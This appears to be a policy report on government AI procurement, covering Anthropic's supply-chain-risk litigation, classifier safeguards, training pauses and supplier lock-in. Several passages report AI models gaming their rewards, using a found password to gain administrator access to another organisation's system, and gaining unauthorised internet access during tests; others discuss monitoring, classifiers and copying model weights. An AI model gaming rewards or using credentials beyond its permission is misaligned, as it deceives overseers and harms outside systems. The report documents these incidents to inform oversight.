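| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, add a malicious function or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, add a malicious function, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" it |
| Court | Federal district court in Northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
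| Ruling | 27 August 2026: designation set aside | 25 September 2026: designation upheld, 2–1 |

In California, Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that it had denied the company a hearing before imposing the penalties. She also found that the law did not support the designation, because setting honest limits in a contract is not sabotage. Her reasoning rested partly on the department's own behaviour. It had threatened to compel Anthropic's services days before the formal determination and was still negotiating a contract a day after it, which a department that feared sabotage would be unlikely to do.

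The D.C. Circuit had declined in April to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed financial harm to one company against judicial interference in military technology during an active conflict.

In September the majority held that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that this could deny the Pentagon a function it needs. The judges did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions but held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). They also rejected the retaliation claim, reasoning that the Pentagon had tolerated the company's advocacy for years and had excluded it because it refused a contract term.

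That reading covers many companies. The National Law Review pointed out that a software company could count as a risk merely because it can cut off a customer who doesn't pay, or because it sends out updates. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, thought the law covered only deliberate subversion or deceit. She warned that Anthropic's replacements would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

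In the second case, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October for a rehearing. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court does not appear to have decided by early December, so the designation upheld in September still stands.

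### How long it took to leave

Civilian agencies quickly stopped using Anthropic's models. On 27 February, the day of Trump's order, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, suspended Claude on its shared AI platform, and the federal personnel office blocked access to it. Within a week the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models. The agency that looks after America's nuclear weapons sent Anthropic stop-work orders and told its teams to pause any funded work that used Claude.

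The military took much longer. On 10 September, 195 days after Hegseth announced the designation, Michael said that about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved to other models. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he expected to finish by the end of the month. The work on Maven had moved "months ago".

This figure comes from a department official who was a party to the dispute. Michael did not say whether he was counting systems, users or something else, and the department does not appear to have since confirmed that it finished. At a steady pace, 90% in 195 days implies 100% in about 217, around the start of October, so his forecast was at least plausible. But the department may well have saved the hardest systems to move for last.

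By then the department had missed its deadline for removing Anthropic's products. Its chief information officer had ordered components to remove them within 180 days, in a memo that one court dates to 5 March and the other to 6 March, so the deadline fell on 1 or 2 September.

Most of the difference in speed probably comes from what each agency was using. An agency can block a staff chatbot in an afternoon, but the military had built Claude into other software and was using it in a war. The Intercept cited a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command relied on Claude in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets, after Hegseth had announced the ban. According to a Washington Post report that Tillipman cites, commanders depended on Claude so heavily that, if Anthropic had told them to stop using it, the administration would have used "government powers" to keep Claude until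 a replacement was ready.

There is little evidence on whether the replacements work as well as Claude. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours on government systems. However, the official blamed the government systems' lack of features such as AI agents and email integration, so the comparison is weak evidence about the models themselves.

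Michael also said the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model, whatever it thought of Anthropic, because any developer can fall behind. The Pentagon had held agreements with four developers since July 2025, but Anthropic was the first to reach classified networks. The Pentagon agreed terms for the other three to do so only after its relationship with Anthropic had broken down. A government can switch quickly to a second supplier only if that supplier's model is already approved and running on the same network.

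### Whether safeguards can do what termination cannot

Tillipman objects that termination comes too late and removes the whole system. Suppose a supplier learns in June that an agency used its model for illegal surveillance in March. Ending the agreement would not undo the surveillance, and it would take the model away from translators and logistics staff whose work nobody objects to. If the supplier sues instead, a court may take years to rule on what the contract meant.

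OpenAI replies that it doesn't have to wait, because it controls the safeguards around its cloud models, which it calls a safety stack. These include classifiers, which are programs that check requests or answers and can flag or block them. OpenAI can update the classifiers at any time, and staff with security clearances help oversee the system. Blocking a prohibited request prevents the misuse without interrupting other users.

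This solves the timing problem and gives OpenAI more practical control than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. Anthropic's usage policy rested only on the customer's promise to comply. The monitoring on Claude Gov recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the system could not block anything. The Pentagon replaced Anthropic with OpenAI, which says it can intervene in a running system.

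A classifier can assess the text of a request but not the legal authority behind it. An instruction to match 5,000 phone numbers with names and addresses might be worded identically whether it came from an investigation with a court order or from an unlawful dragnet. Classifiers will work best on requests that are objectionable whoever makes them, which excludes many hard cases in surveillance.

It is also unclear whose decision prevails if a safeguard blocks a lawful use, a question Tillipman raised in March. In his January memo, Hegseth told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints" that may limit lawful military uses, and Tillipman reads this as covering technical safeguards as well as contract terms. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that they do not get to make operational decisions. He hoped the government would keep working with OpenAI because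 its models were good, "even if our safety stack annoys them". He also expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer to do whatever the government wanted.

The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes OpenAI's position riskier. If training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation, then updating a classifier to block them probably does too. A future defence secretary who disliked one of OpenAI's safeguards could cite the Anthropic ruling.

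OpenAI's safeguards can therefore prevent some misuse during a contract, which terminating the contract can't do, but they may last only as long as the Pentagon accepts them. The blacked-out "System Oversight" section may show whether the Pentagon has promised to accept them.

### A similar rule for civilian agencies

GSA has proposed to extend "any lawful use" to civilian purchases. Its draft clause, 552.239-7001 in the agency's acquisition regulation (GSAR), would prohibit an AI system from refusing to produce outputs or analyses because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". Tillipman described the clause as a draft in March 2026, and it would take effect only once GSA adopted it and put it into contracts.

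A case from 2025 shows why an agency might want such a clause. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to make the model suitable for the CDC's work. With the GSA clause in its contract, the CDC could have insisted on a solution instead of relying on the supplier's cooperation.

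But the same refusals also protect against misuse. If a government scientist can use a model to learn how a pathogen spreads, so can someone who has stolen that scientist's password. If "discretionary" means anything the law does not require, a company might have to remove its voluntary safeguards for government users or stop selling to the government. A narrower clause could require suppliers to list their restrictions before signing and to review disputed refusals within a few days.

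A standard clause would also apply to companies with less bargaining power than Anthropic, which was able to argue with the Pentagon over its two limits for several months. A small company that sells to civilian agencies through GSA would more likely have to accept the clause as written or lose the sale.

### What happened to Anthropic's development work

The government's orders concerned who could buy and use Claude. None of them required Anthropic to stop training models, and the company continued to do so. On 7 April, five weeks after the formal designation, it announced Mythos, the model that prompted South Korea's frontier project.

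Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. But on 19 November it listed on Nasdaq and raised $81.3 billion, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. That sum is about 400 times the ceiling of its Pentagon agreement.

Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity between Anthropic and military contractors might have affected development much more. Amazon, for example, sells computing power to both Anthropic and the military, so it would have had to choose between them. But Lin found that the law gave Hegseth no power to impose such a ban. The ban would also have been an odd way to control a dangerous technology, because the dispute was about whether Anthropic would permit more uses of its model. A developer that accepted every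 military use could have continued training models of any kind.

The government kept using Anthropic's new models. News reports in the California court record indicate that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began deploying Mythos in the spring. Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported that when Michael was asked on CNBC on 20 November whether the department still used Claude, he said it did not for "war activities". That answer does not rule out other uses. On 1 December, unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported that Anthropic had opened a newer version, Mythos 5.2, to vetted public-sector cybersecurity teams through Amazon's cloud for the US government.

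## What continues after public money ends

Anthropic could keep training models after the Pentagon dropped it because it held the weights, employed the engineers and had other customers to pay for the computing. A developer that depends mainly on public money has fewer resources to continue with, but cancelling its programme still leaves files, machines and skilled people. These will end up with someone even if the funder didn't plan for it.

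### What a cancelled programme leaves behind

Model weights are the hardest item to control because they are easy to copy. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive and could be sent over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in about 27 minutes. The developer keeps the files by default. Standard contract clauses deal with software and data but seldom mention weights, so a funder that wants rights over them should name them in the contract.

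A funder can freeze a model by encrypting its weights and splitting the key with the developer, so that neither can open the file alone. However, processors have to decrypt the weights to run the model, and anyone with enough access to a running system might copy the decrypted weights. Introducing a split key only after a programme stops does not secure copies made earlier.

To delete the model, the two sides can destroy the key, but they also have to deal with earlier versions of the model, because developers save copies at intervals during training. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model was gaming its rewards, and restarted from an earlier copy, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Such copies let a developer pause training and later resume where it stopped, but an order to delete "the final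 model" could leave a nearly identical one in storage.

Nobody can prove that no copy of a model's weights exists, but a funder can make one less likely by limiting who can access the weights and what can leave the network. Anthropic says it has cut the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and that it blocks outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default. Deleting a model too early can also hinder an investigation. A month after disclosing that its models had entered real computer systems during tests, Anthropic was still rerunning them to find out why. A funder should therefore freeze a dangerous model and delete it only after investigators have finished.

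A funder can keep a programme's files more easily than its people. It cannot make engineers forget what they learned or, in most countries, order them to stay in their jobs, but it can pay them to do other work. In 1992 the United States, Japan, Russia and the European Community agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian research so that they had less reason to sell their skills abroad. An equivalent for AI would be expensive because private developers want the same people.

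Someone needs to switch off systems already in use, because an AI agent may have passwords and scheduled tasks that outlast the contract. A forgotten password can lead to damage. In one failed test, an early Anthropic model found a stored password and used it to gain administrator access to another organisation's system, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*.

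| What is left | Who holds it by default | What the funder can do after a stop | What it should agree beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Developer | Very little without a contractual right | Who holds copies and keys, and when to freeze or delete them |
| Code | Developer, sometimes with a licence for the funder | Use what the licence covers | Delivery of the training code as well as the product |
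| Training data | Whoever owns or licensed it | Withdraw its own data, though the model keeps what it learned | A licence in the funder's name, for this programme only |
| Computing site | Owner of the site | Close accounts if it owns the machines | A right to reclaim capacity |
| Staff | No one; they can leave | Offer them other work | Retention pay and notice periods |
| Know-how | Staff, and anyone who has read the published work | Restrict classified parts | A review before publication |
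| Systems in use | Users, who depend on the developer for updates or access | Keep running an installed copy if its licence allows | A handover period and a list of every agent's credentials |

### The laboratory, the customer and the shareholder

A state laboratory is the easiest developer to stop. In 1993 the US Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a largely federally funded particle accelerator in Texas, after the project had spent about $2 billion. Construction stopped with the tunnel partly dug because nobody else wanted to finish it.

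An AI laboratory's work is more portable. Suppose 60% of its spending went on experiments that showed which methods fail. If its staff join a company, they can skip those experiments and rebuild the model for about 40% of the original cost. If the company can also get the weights, it hardly has to rebuild anything. Ending the funding therefore stops the work only if the state keeps the weights and the people who trained the model don't carry on elsewhere.

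A company for which the government is a small customer will lose little revenue when public money ends. Anthropic had $16.8 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and $131 billion on hand, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. At that rate, the $200 million ceiling of its Pentagon agreement equals about 26 hours of revenue. The company has also committed to roughly $800 billion of computing, so it has a strong reason to keep using it.

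When a government stops funding a joint venture, private investors can gain more from finishing the project if they receive the government's shares. Suppose the government and the investors each own half of a venture that needs another 60 to finish a model worth 90. If they share the cost, the investors pay 30, receive 45 and gain 15. If the government instead stops paying and gives its shares to the investors, they pay the whole 60, receive the whole 90 and gain 30, twice as much.

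If the government keeps its half and pays nothing, the investors would pay 60 for a return of 45, so they should stop. The venture can avoid this by selling new shares. The whole venture is worth 30 (90 − 60) before the last 60 is invested, so investors who put in 60 at a fair price receive two-thirds of the enlarged company. With their old shares, they own five-sixths, worth 75, and gain 15 just as before.

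To stop the work, the government would need a veto over the issue of new shares and over any sale of the model's weights to another company. Without those rights, the government can leave and the venture will stop only if the investors cannot find the money or never believed in the model. South Korea's science ministry could still negotiate such a veto for its frontier project.

### Who could halt a training run in 2026

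OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped parts of their training in 2026. The table draws on Anthropic, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* and an announcement by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, which StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of general data.

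| Developer and time | What stopped | Reason given | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, after the July hack of Hugging Face | Some frontier training for two weeks, and a large reinforcement learning run for longer | To strengthen isolation, monitoring and alignment training | OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August |
| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk reinforcement learning tasks, for several weeks | To add monitoring that can block an action in real time | Most training had resumed by 31 August |
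| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models, for 11 days | A model had gained limited internet access | OpenAI resumed on 1 October |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks | To protect the weights better and improve alignment | Due to start in January |

In each case the company decided when to stop and when to start again. In August, OpenAI "voluntarily informed the administration" that it would delay its Astra model, according to a White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The pauses were also partial. Smaller-scale training and evaluations continued while OpenAI's largest runs were on hold, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

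Outsiders could not reliably tell who had paused. In mid-August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's pause with Anthropic's insistence that its safety measures made slowing down unnecessary. Two weeks later, Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported Anthropic's disclosure that it had slowed parts of its development and testing after the incidents. A ministry that relied on public statements would have been misinformed for those two weeks.

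Outside evaluators had no power over the restarts either. Three weeks after OpenAI resumed training in October, METR and Redwood Research had not verified its repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. The company removed that pledge in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. It blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, Firstpost reported. One executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

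Nine months later, Anthropic unilaterally delayed its next model anyway. It was able to absorb the delay, and Amodei said no incident had forced the decision. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that the company may extend the delay if it is dissatisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build more capable ones. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, more than four times as long, which suggests that Anthropic would accept a much longer wait if its rivals had to wait too.

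The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can check when the security work is finished. But it accepts that the schedule did move, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement carries legal risk. Securities law therefore gives outsiders some assurance that the delay is real, but no power to extend it.

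### Would a rival simply carry on?

Stopping a troubled programme can hand the lead to a private or foreign rival, as its supporters will argue, only if the programme is ahead. South Korea's best contest model scored about three-quarters as high as the leading model, so if the contest ended, the country would lose some home-grown capability but no rival would gain the lead as a result.

The rivals must also keep going at full speed. Some of them would, but a follower that copies the leader's methods, hires its staff or steals its weights will slow down when the leader stops. Restraint can also spread. When Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, OpenAI made the same commitment. However, thezvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the evaluators have not received the full access the companies promised. No rival appears to have matched Anthropic's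 training delay by early December, and delaying training is a far greater sacrifice than hosting evaluators.

The pause also has to be long enough for a company to lose its lead. Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would use up 12–23% of that lead over China, but almost half of a three-month lead over another American company. The rivals most likely to overtake are therefore other American companies, which an American law could bind.

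Finally, the rival's lead has to do more harm than the stop prevents. Take the invented programme again, with a dangerous model that would cost another 80 to finish and do harm worth 200, and a settlement of 15 for stopping. Let *r* be the chance that a rival builds an equally harmful model anyway, and *k* the extra harm from having that rival in front. If a second such model would add no further harm, stopping is better when

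65 + 200(1 − *r*) > *r* × *k*.

If there is an even chance that a rival will build the model, *k* would have to exceed 330 to justify carrying on. If the rival is certain to build it, the threshold falls to 65. The objection can therefore be right, but its supporters have to explain why the model would be so much worse if someone else built it, as well as argue that someone else will.

Amodei makes the best-known version of the argument. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress, but *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. thezvi replies that the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, particularly if the worry is that China would push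 the frontier itself. He also sees no explanation of how Amodei would know when to stop.

### What governments can already do to rivals

A government has more influence over a developer than its contracts alone give it. Suppose a company has a $10 billion computing site ready but lacks permission to connect it to the grid. At a 10% cost of capital, a year's wait costs $1 billion, five times the ceiling of one Pentagon agreement. But much of this influence comes from powers that lawmakers created for other purposes.

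| Lever | Does the power exist? | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|
| Access to state-owned computers | Yes, as owner | Runs on other machines |
| Conditions in leases of public land | Yes, for new leases | Sites on private land |
| Conditions on grid connections | Yes, for cost and reliability; a rule on model safety would probably need new law | Sites already connected |
| Security clearances | Yes | All unclassified work, including training |
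| Export controls on chips | Yes | Chips that rivals already have or make themselves |
| A regulator's order to block a training run | Proposed in the United States | Every run, until a law passes |
| A coordinated pause | Proposed | Every run, until developers agree; afterwards, those of any developer that stays out |

Export controls are the best answer to the foreign version of the objection, because they already exist and directly limit a rival's supply of processors. Amodei wants to keep them while the United States seeks cooperation with China, and he is asking Congress for three more bills to restrain Chinese developers. Withdrawing a company's security clearance is a much weaker measure than it sounds. The company would be shut out of secret work, but its engineers could still train commercial models, which requires no clearance.

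Officials also have to use these powers for their proper purpose. If an official delayed a permit to punish a company for its public statements, the company could bring a retaliation claim like the one Anthropic won in California. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model from the market. That could make a dangerous model less profitable, but the power applies to supply, so a developer elsewhere could still train the model.

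A coordinated pause would answer the objection about rivals most directly, but no mechanism for one exists. Anthropic says the world would benefit from a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing". The word "lawful" matters because competitors who agree to hold back their products may break competition law. The White House accord does not solve that problem. The United States has taken steps towards an incident hotline with China, but it would let the two governments talk after an incident without committing either to stop training.

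Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but asks why the industry should police itself when Amodei's company is winning the race. Amodei's November proposals partly answer this. They would let regulators block the training or use of models above certain capability thresholds if the safeguards were inadequate, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Such a law would let a government halt a training run it had not funded. The government might also have to halt one it had funded, and a state that owned half of a national developer would then be deciding whether to block its own investment.

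## How programmes become hard to leave

A government can have the legal power to end a programme and still find it harder to leave than to continue, even when something better is available. Economists call this lock-in. An agency is locked in to a supplier when its software, data and approvals fit only one company's model. It is locked in to a technical design when it could change companies, but any new one would have to build the same kind of system. A government can also become locked in to the programme itself, because the people who depend on its funding defend it whether or not the technology works.

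### When the worse supplier keeps the contract

Suppose an agency will need an AI system for two more years. A rival offers one that would be worth 25 more each year than the system it has, but moving would cost 60. The agency should switch only if

yearly gain × years left > switching cost.

The gain here is 50, which is less than the cost of switching, so the agency should keep the worse system. If portable data and software had cut that cost to 20, switching would leave the agency 30 better off.

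Unlike escalation of commitment, this can happen without anyone being stubborn. An official who faces a switching cost of 60 is right to stay. If the agency made a mistake, it was years earlier, when it signed a contract that made switching so expensive.

| Years the advantage lasts | Rival's total advantage | Switching cost | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 60 | Stay |
| 2 | 50 | 20 | Switch |
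| 3 | 75 | 60 | Switch |
| ½ | 12.5 | 20 | Stay |

With three years left, the agency should have switched even at the higher cost, so putting off the comparison for a year can make a worthwhile switch a bad one. The case in the last row may be the most common in frontier AI. If the current supplier will catch up within six months, even a switching cost of 20 is too much, and an agency that switched suppliers for every new model would waste a lot of money.

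The current supplier can make the same calculation. If moving costs 60, it can raise its charges by almost 10 over the two years without losing the customer. If moving costs only 20, it has to offer price cuts or model improvements worth about 30 in total to keep the contract. Portability can therefore save an agency money even if the agency never changes supplier.

### What ties an agency to one model

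This invented breakdown shows where a switching cost of 60 might come from, and how an agency could bring it down to 20.

| Task | Cost without preparation | Cost with preparation | What the agency does beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting instructions and tool connections | 15 | 5 | Connects its tools through a common interface |
| Getting security approval for the new model | 20 | 5 | Has a rival's model approved early |
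| Converting data and records | 15 | 2 | Keeps them in an open format |
| Adapting the new model to the work | 10 | 8 | Keeps the training examples and tests |
| Total | 60 | 20 | |

A common interface lets an agency plug in another model, but it cannot make the two models behave alike. Staff write their instructions (prompts) by trial and error, and a prompt that produces a table with one model may produce three paragraphs with another. For an agent that can send emails or change records, someone also has to check that the new model uses each tool safely.

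Security approval can delay the adoption of a better model by months. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22), a 2025 purchasing memo from the White House budget office (OMB), requires an official to authorise an AI system that runs as a federal information system before an agency deploys it. The shortage of approved alternatives is probably one reason the Pentagon needed more than six months to move most of its classified work off Claude.

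Data can also be hard to move. Many AI systems search documents by turning each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents its meaning. Another company's embedding model generally produces numbers that don't match, so an agency that switches suppliers has to process every document again. This is tedious but possible if the agency kept the originals. It may lose its staff's corrections to past answers, however, if the only copy is in the old supplier's system.

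Adapted models can also tie an agency to one developer. A developer can train a model further on an agency's examples and store the result as a small file of changes to the original weights. The file works only with that original model, so an agency that owns the file still needs a licence for the model. The examples are more useful to own, because the agency can use them to adapt another developer's model.

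### Licences that stop short of repairs

A licence may let the government use a system but not change it. Trope's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* explains that the Pentagon usually bought the technical data it needed to operate and maintain its equipment, but its rights to that data seldom covered upgrades. This gave the original manufacturers a monopoly on that work. The paper cites a 2006 report by Congress's audit office, which found that missing data rights had limited the Army's and Air Force's plans for maintaining equipment such as the C-17 transport aircraft and the F-22 fighter.

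In August 2025 the Pentagon published a guide for contracting officers on securing rights in military AI systems. The department wants to be able to modify and upgrade those systems, in some cases without the original developer. This is harder for a frontier model than for an aircraft, where a mechanic with the right drawings can make a replacement part. Making a much better version of a model takes a great many processors and probably the training code and data, as well as the weights. If the model runs only in the supplier's cloud, the government doesn't have the weights and can't run the model once its licence ends.

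### From prototype to production without a new competition

American law gives the developer of a successful military prototype an advantage over later rivals. Under the United States Code's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*, as amended to December 2024, the Pentagon can follow a prototype other transaction agreement (OT) with a production contract without holding a new competition. It can do this only if it used competitive procedures to choose the developer and determines that the developer completed the prototype successfully.

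The law defines both "prototype" and "production" broadly. A prototype can be a new military use of commercial technology or even a business process. Production includes work to "sustain, or otherwise implement" the result for continued or expanded use, which could easily cover years of access to a chatbot.

If the follow-on contract is expected to cost more than $100 million, including all options, a senior official must state in writing that using this authority is essential to critical national security objectives. The official must also notify the congressional defence committees, but only "at the time" of using the authority, so the committees have little chance to object first. For a prototype expected to cost more than $500 million, the law requires 30 days' notice.

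The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with four AI companies were prototype other transactions (OTs). If it chose those companies competitively and their prototypes succeed, it can award them production agreements without holding a new competition, even if a fifth company has since built a better model. The original competition would then determine who supplies a system for years, even though the companies were bidding to build something nobody had tried yet.

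A good argument for the rule is that a company has less reason to spend its own money proving an idea if it expects to compete again afterwards. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) cites research by Belenzon and Cioaca which found that government research contracts attract private research spending because they may lead to later sales without competition. Ending those sales would reduce lock-in, but companies would probably also invest less in prototypes.

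The rule also doesn't oblige the developer to stay. Google built image-recognition software for drone footage under the Pentagon's Project Maven. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter against the work, and Google later declined to seek follow-on contracts, as Trope recounts. A government that relies on one developer for the next stage needs a plan in case that developer declines to continue.

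### Designs, specifications and repeat winners

A government can replace its supplier and still be stuck with an old design. For example, programmers tune training software to a particular family of chips. If South Korea builds its frontier project around 10,000 Nvidia processors and a cheaper Korean chip appears in 2029, the cost of switching will include rewriting and retesting that software as well as buying the new chips.

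The US Army hopes to limit this problem in the replacement for its Bradley fighting vehicle. Howell and colleagues quote a general who expects the new vehicle's modular design to make everything from guns to engines easy to swap. However, modular design requires engineers to keep to fixed connections between parts, even when a tighter fit would perform better.

Governments often write specifications so narrow that they commit themselves to a design before anyone builds anything. Howell and colleagues measured the effect of this by comparing the US Air Force's open small-business competitions, which accepted any idea, with its conventional ones, which set narrow topics.

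The researchers had data on 21,365 proposals from 6,701 companies between 2003 and 2019. Their main comparison used the 2,283 companies that applied in 2017–19 and had never won before. Three evaluators scored each proposal independently, and the available money determined the cutoff. The researchers compared companies just above the cutoff with those just below it, as Howell did in her study of the Energy Department's grants. The evaluators could not easily push a favourite over the cutoff. About 81% of applicants had at least one score out of step with their overall result, such as a losing applicant that scored higher on technology than the weakest winner.

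| Later outcome | Effect of winning an open award | Effect of winning a conventional award |
|---|---|---|
| Defence contract outside the small-business programme | Up 11.4 percentage points | No significant effect |
| Venture capital | Up about 12 points | No effect |
| Any patent | Up 8.9 points | Slightly negative, weak evidence |
| Further small-business awards | No effect | Positive, weak evidence |

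The last row measures lock-in. Winning a conventional award seemed to make a company much more likely to win further awards of the same kind, but did not improve its chances of selling a working product to the military. Policymakers call companies that rely on such awards "SBIR mills", after the Small Business Innovation Research programme. The estimate is imprecise, and Howell and colleagues advise caution. The effect was smaller but still positive when they included all proposals since 2003.

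The open competitions also attracted different companies. Their applicants were more likely to be in places such as Silicon Valley, and about 9.7% had already raised venture capital, compared with 2.3% in the conventional competitions. But openness seems to have helped even among similar companies. Among 507 companies that had applied to a conventional competition before an open one, winning an open award raised the chance of a later defence contract by about 15 percentage points.

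These results are encouraging even though the open awards were smaller (about $50,000, compared with $150,000). But they come from small companies, and the researchers think open competitions suit technologies that are modular and widely used. That description fits an agency that wants new uses for existing models, but not a ministry that wants one enormous training run, because few companies could make a credible proposal.

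An open competition can also produce the next incumbent. The weapons company Anduril won its first federal contract through an open Air Force award in 2019 and went on to receive at least $756 million in military contracts by the end of 2023. The military will have to keep looking for competitors to Anduril, or it may become as dependent on Anduril as it has been on its older suppliers. In 1976 the big defence contractors produced about 15% more innovations than similar companies outside defence, judged by patents and how often later patents cited them. By 2019 they produced 15–40% fewer than those companies but had lost no market share, according to Microeconomic Insights' *How to get Better Innovation by Opening up R&D Procurement*. Patents are an imperfect measure, especially for secret work, but a customer with good alternatives would normally have bought less from the contractors as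 they fell behind.

### Programmes with a home district

*The Technology Pork Barrel* (1991), by the economists Linda Cohen and Roger Noll, is the best-known account of why governments keep funding failed technology. They studied six American programmes, including a supersonic airliner, the Space Shuttle and an effort to make synthetic fuel from coal. They judged only NASA's work on communications satellites clearly worth its cost, and the government ended it early.

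They start with who gains from the spending. Research is fairly cheap and has few supporters. Once construction starts, large sums go to particular companies and towns, which benefit from the work even if the finished technology is useless. A $1 billion project costs each of 150 million taxpayers less than $7, so few will bother to complain. The same $1 billion could pay 5,000 people in one district $100,000 a year for two years, and their representative will hear from all of them if the project is in danger. Politicians also have a reason to start building before the research is ready.

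In 1977 President Carter tried to cancel the Clinch River breeder reactor in Tennessee, but Congress kept funding it until 1983, even though uranium had turned out to be plentiful and a reactor that made its own fuel was no longer urgent. Howard Baker, the Republican leader in the Senate, represented Tennessee.

However, the money already spent on the Superconducting Super Collider did not protect it, and Congress cancelled the particle accelerator with its tunnel partly dug. Many states had supported the collider while they hoped to host it, but most lost interest after Texas won the site in 1988. In June 1993 the House of Representatives saved the space station, which had contractors in far more states, by a single vote. The next day it voted heavily against the collider. Geography was not the only reason the collider lost. Its costs were also rising, it had little foreign funding, and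 Congress was worried about the deficit.

Data centres share several features with these projects. Each is tied to a particular place, where local politicians have publicly supported it and a grid operator has built a power line for it. Data centres also employ far more people during construction than afterwards, so local pressure to continue will be strongest while they are being built, which is also when stopping would save the most money.

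Unlike a half-dug tunnel, a data centre has other possible users. A region could keep the building even if it lost the national model, so its politicians have less reason to defend the model. The processors also need replacing every few years, and each replacement gives the funder another chance to decide whether to continue. Funders get few such chances with a reactor or an accelerator once it is running.

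Programmes are also harder to leave when they are spread across many sites. Several governments may already have construction sites they want to protect by the time the EU decides most of the public funding for its AI gigafactories in its next long-term budget. In the United States, officials could drop any one of the Genesis Mission's 278 projects without much trouble, but ending the whole mission would upset people in many congressional districts.

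A funder can weaken this kind of lock-in by approving the data centre and the model separately, with a plan for who would use the data centre if the model failed. However, the public may have to pay for empty capacity until another tenant is found. The plan also makes the data centre easier to approve, and politicians may end up defending one that nobody needs.

### What the American purchasing memo requires

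Most remedies for supplier lock-in appear in M-25-22. OMB requires agencies to include AI contract terms that reduce the risk of switching becoming too expensive. The terms can cover knowledge transfer to a successor, portability of data and models, rights to code and models produced under the contract, and clear pricing. When an agency tests a system independently, it must use its own data, which the supplier should not be able to see. The agency can run the same tests on a rival's model, which also makes switching easier.

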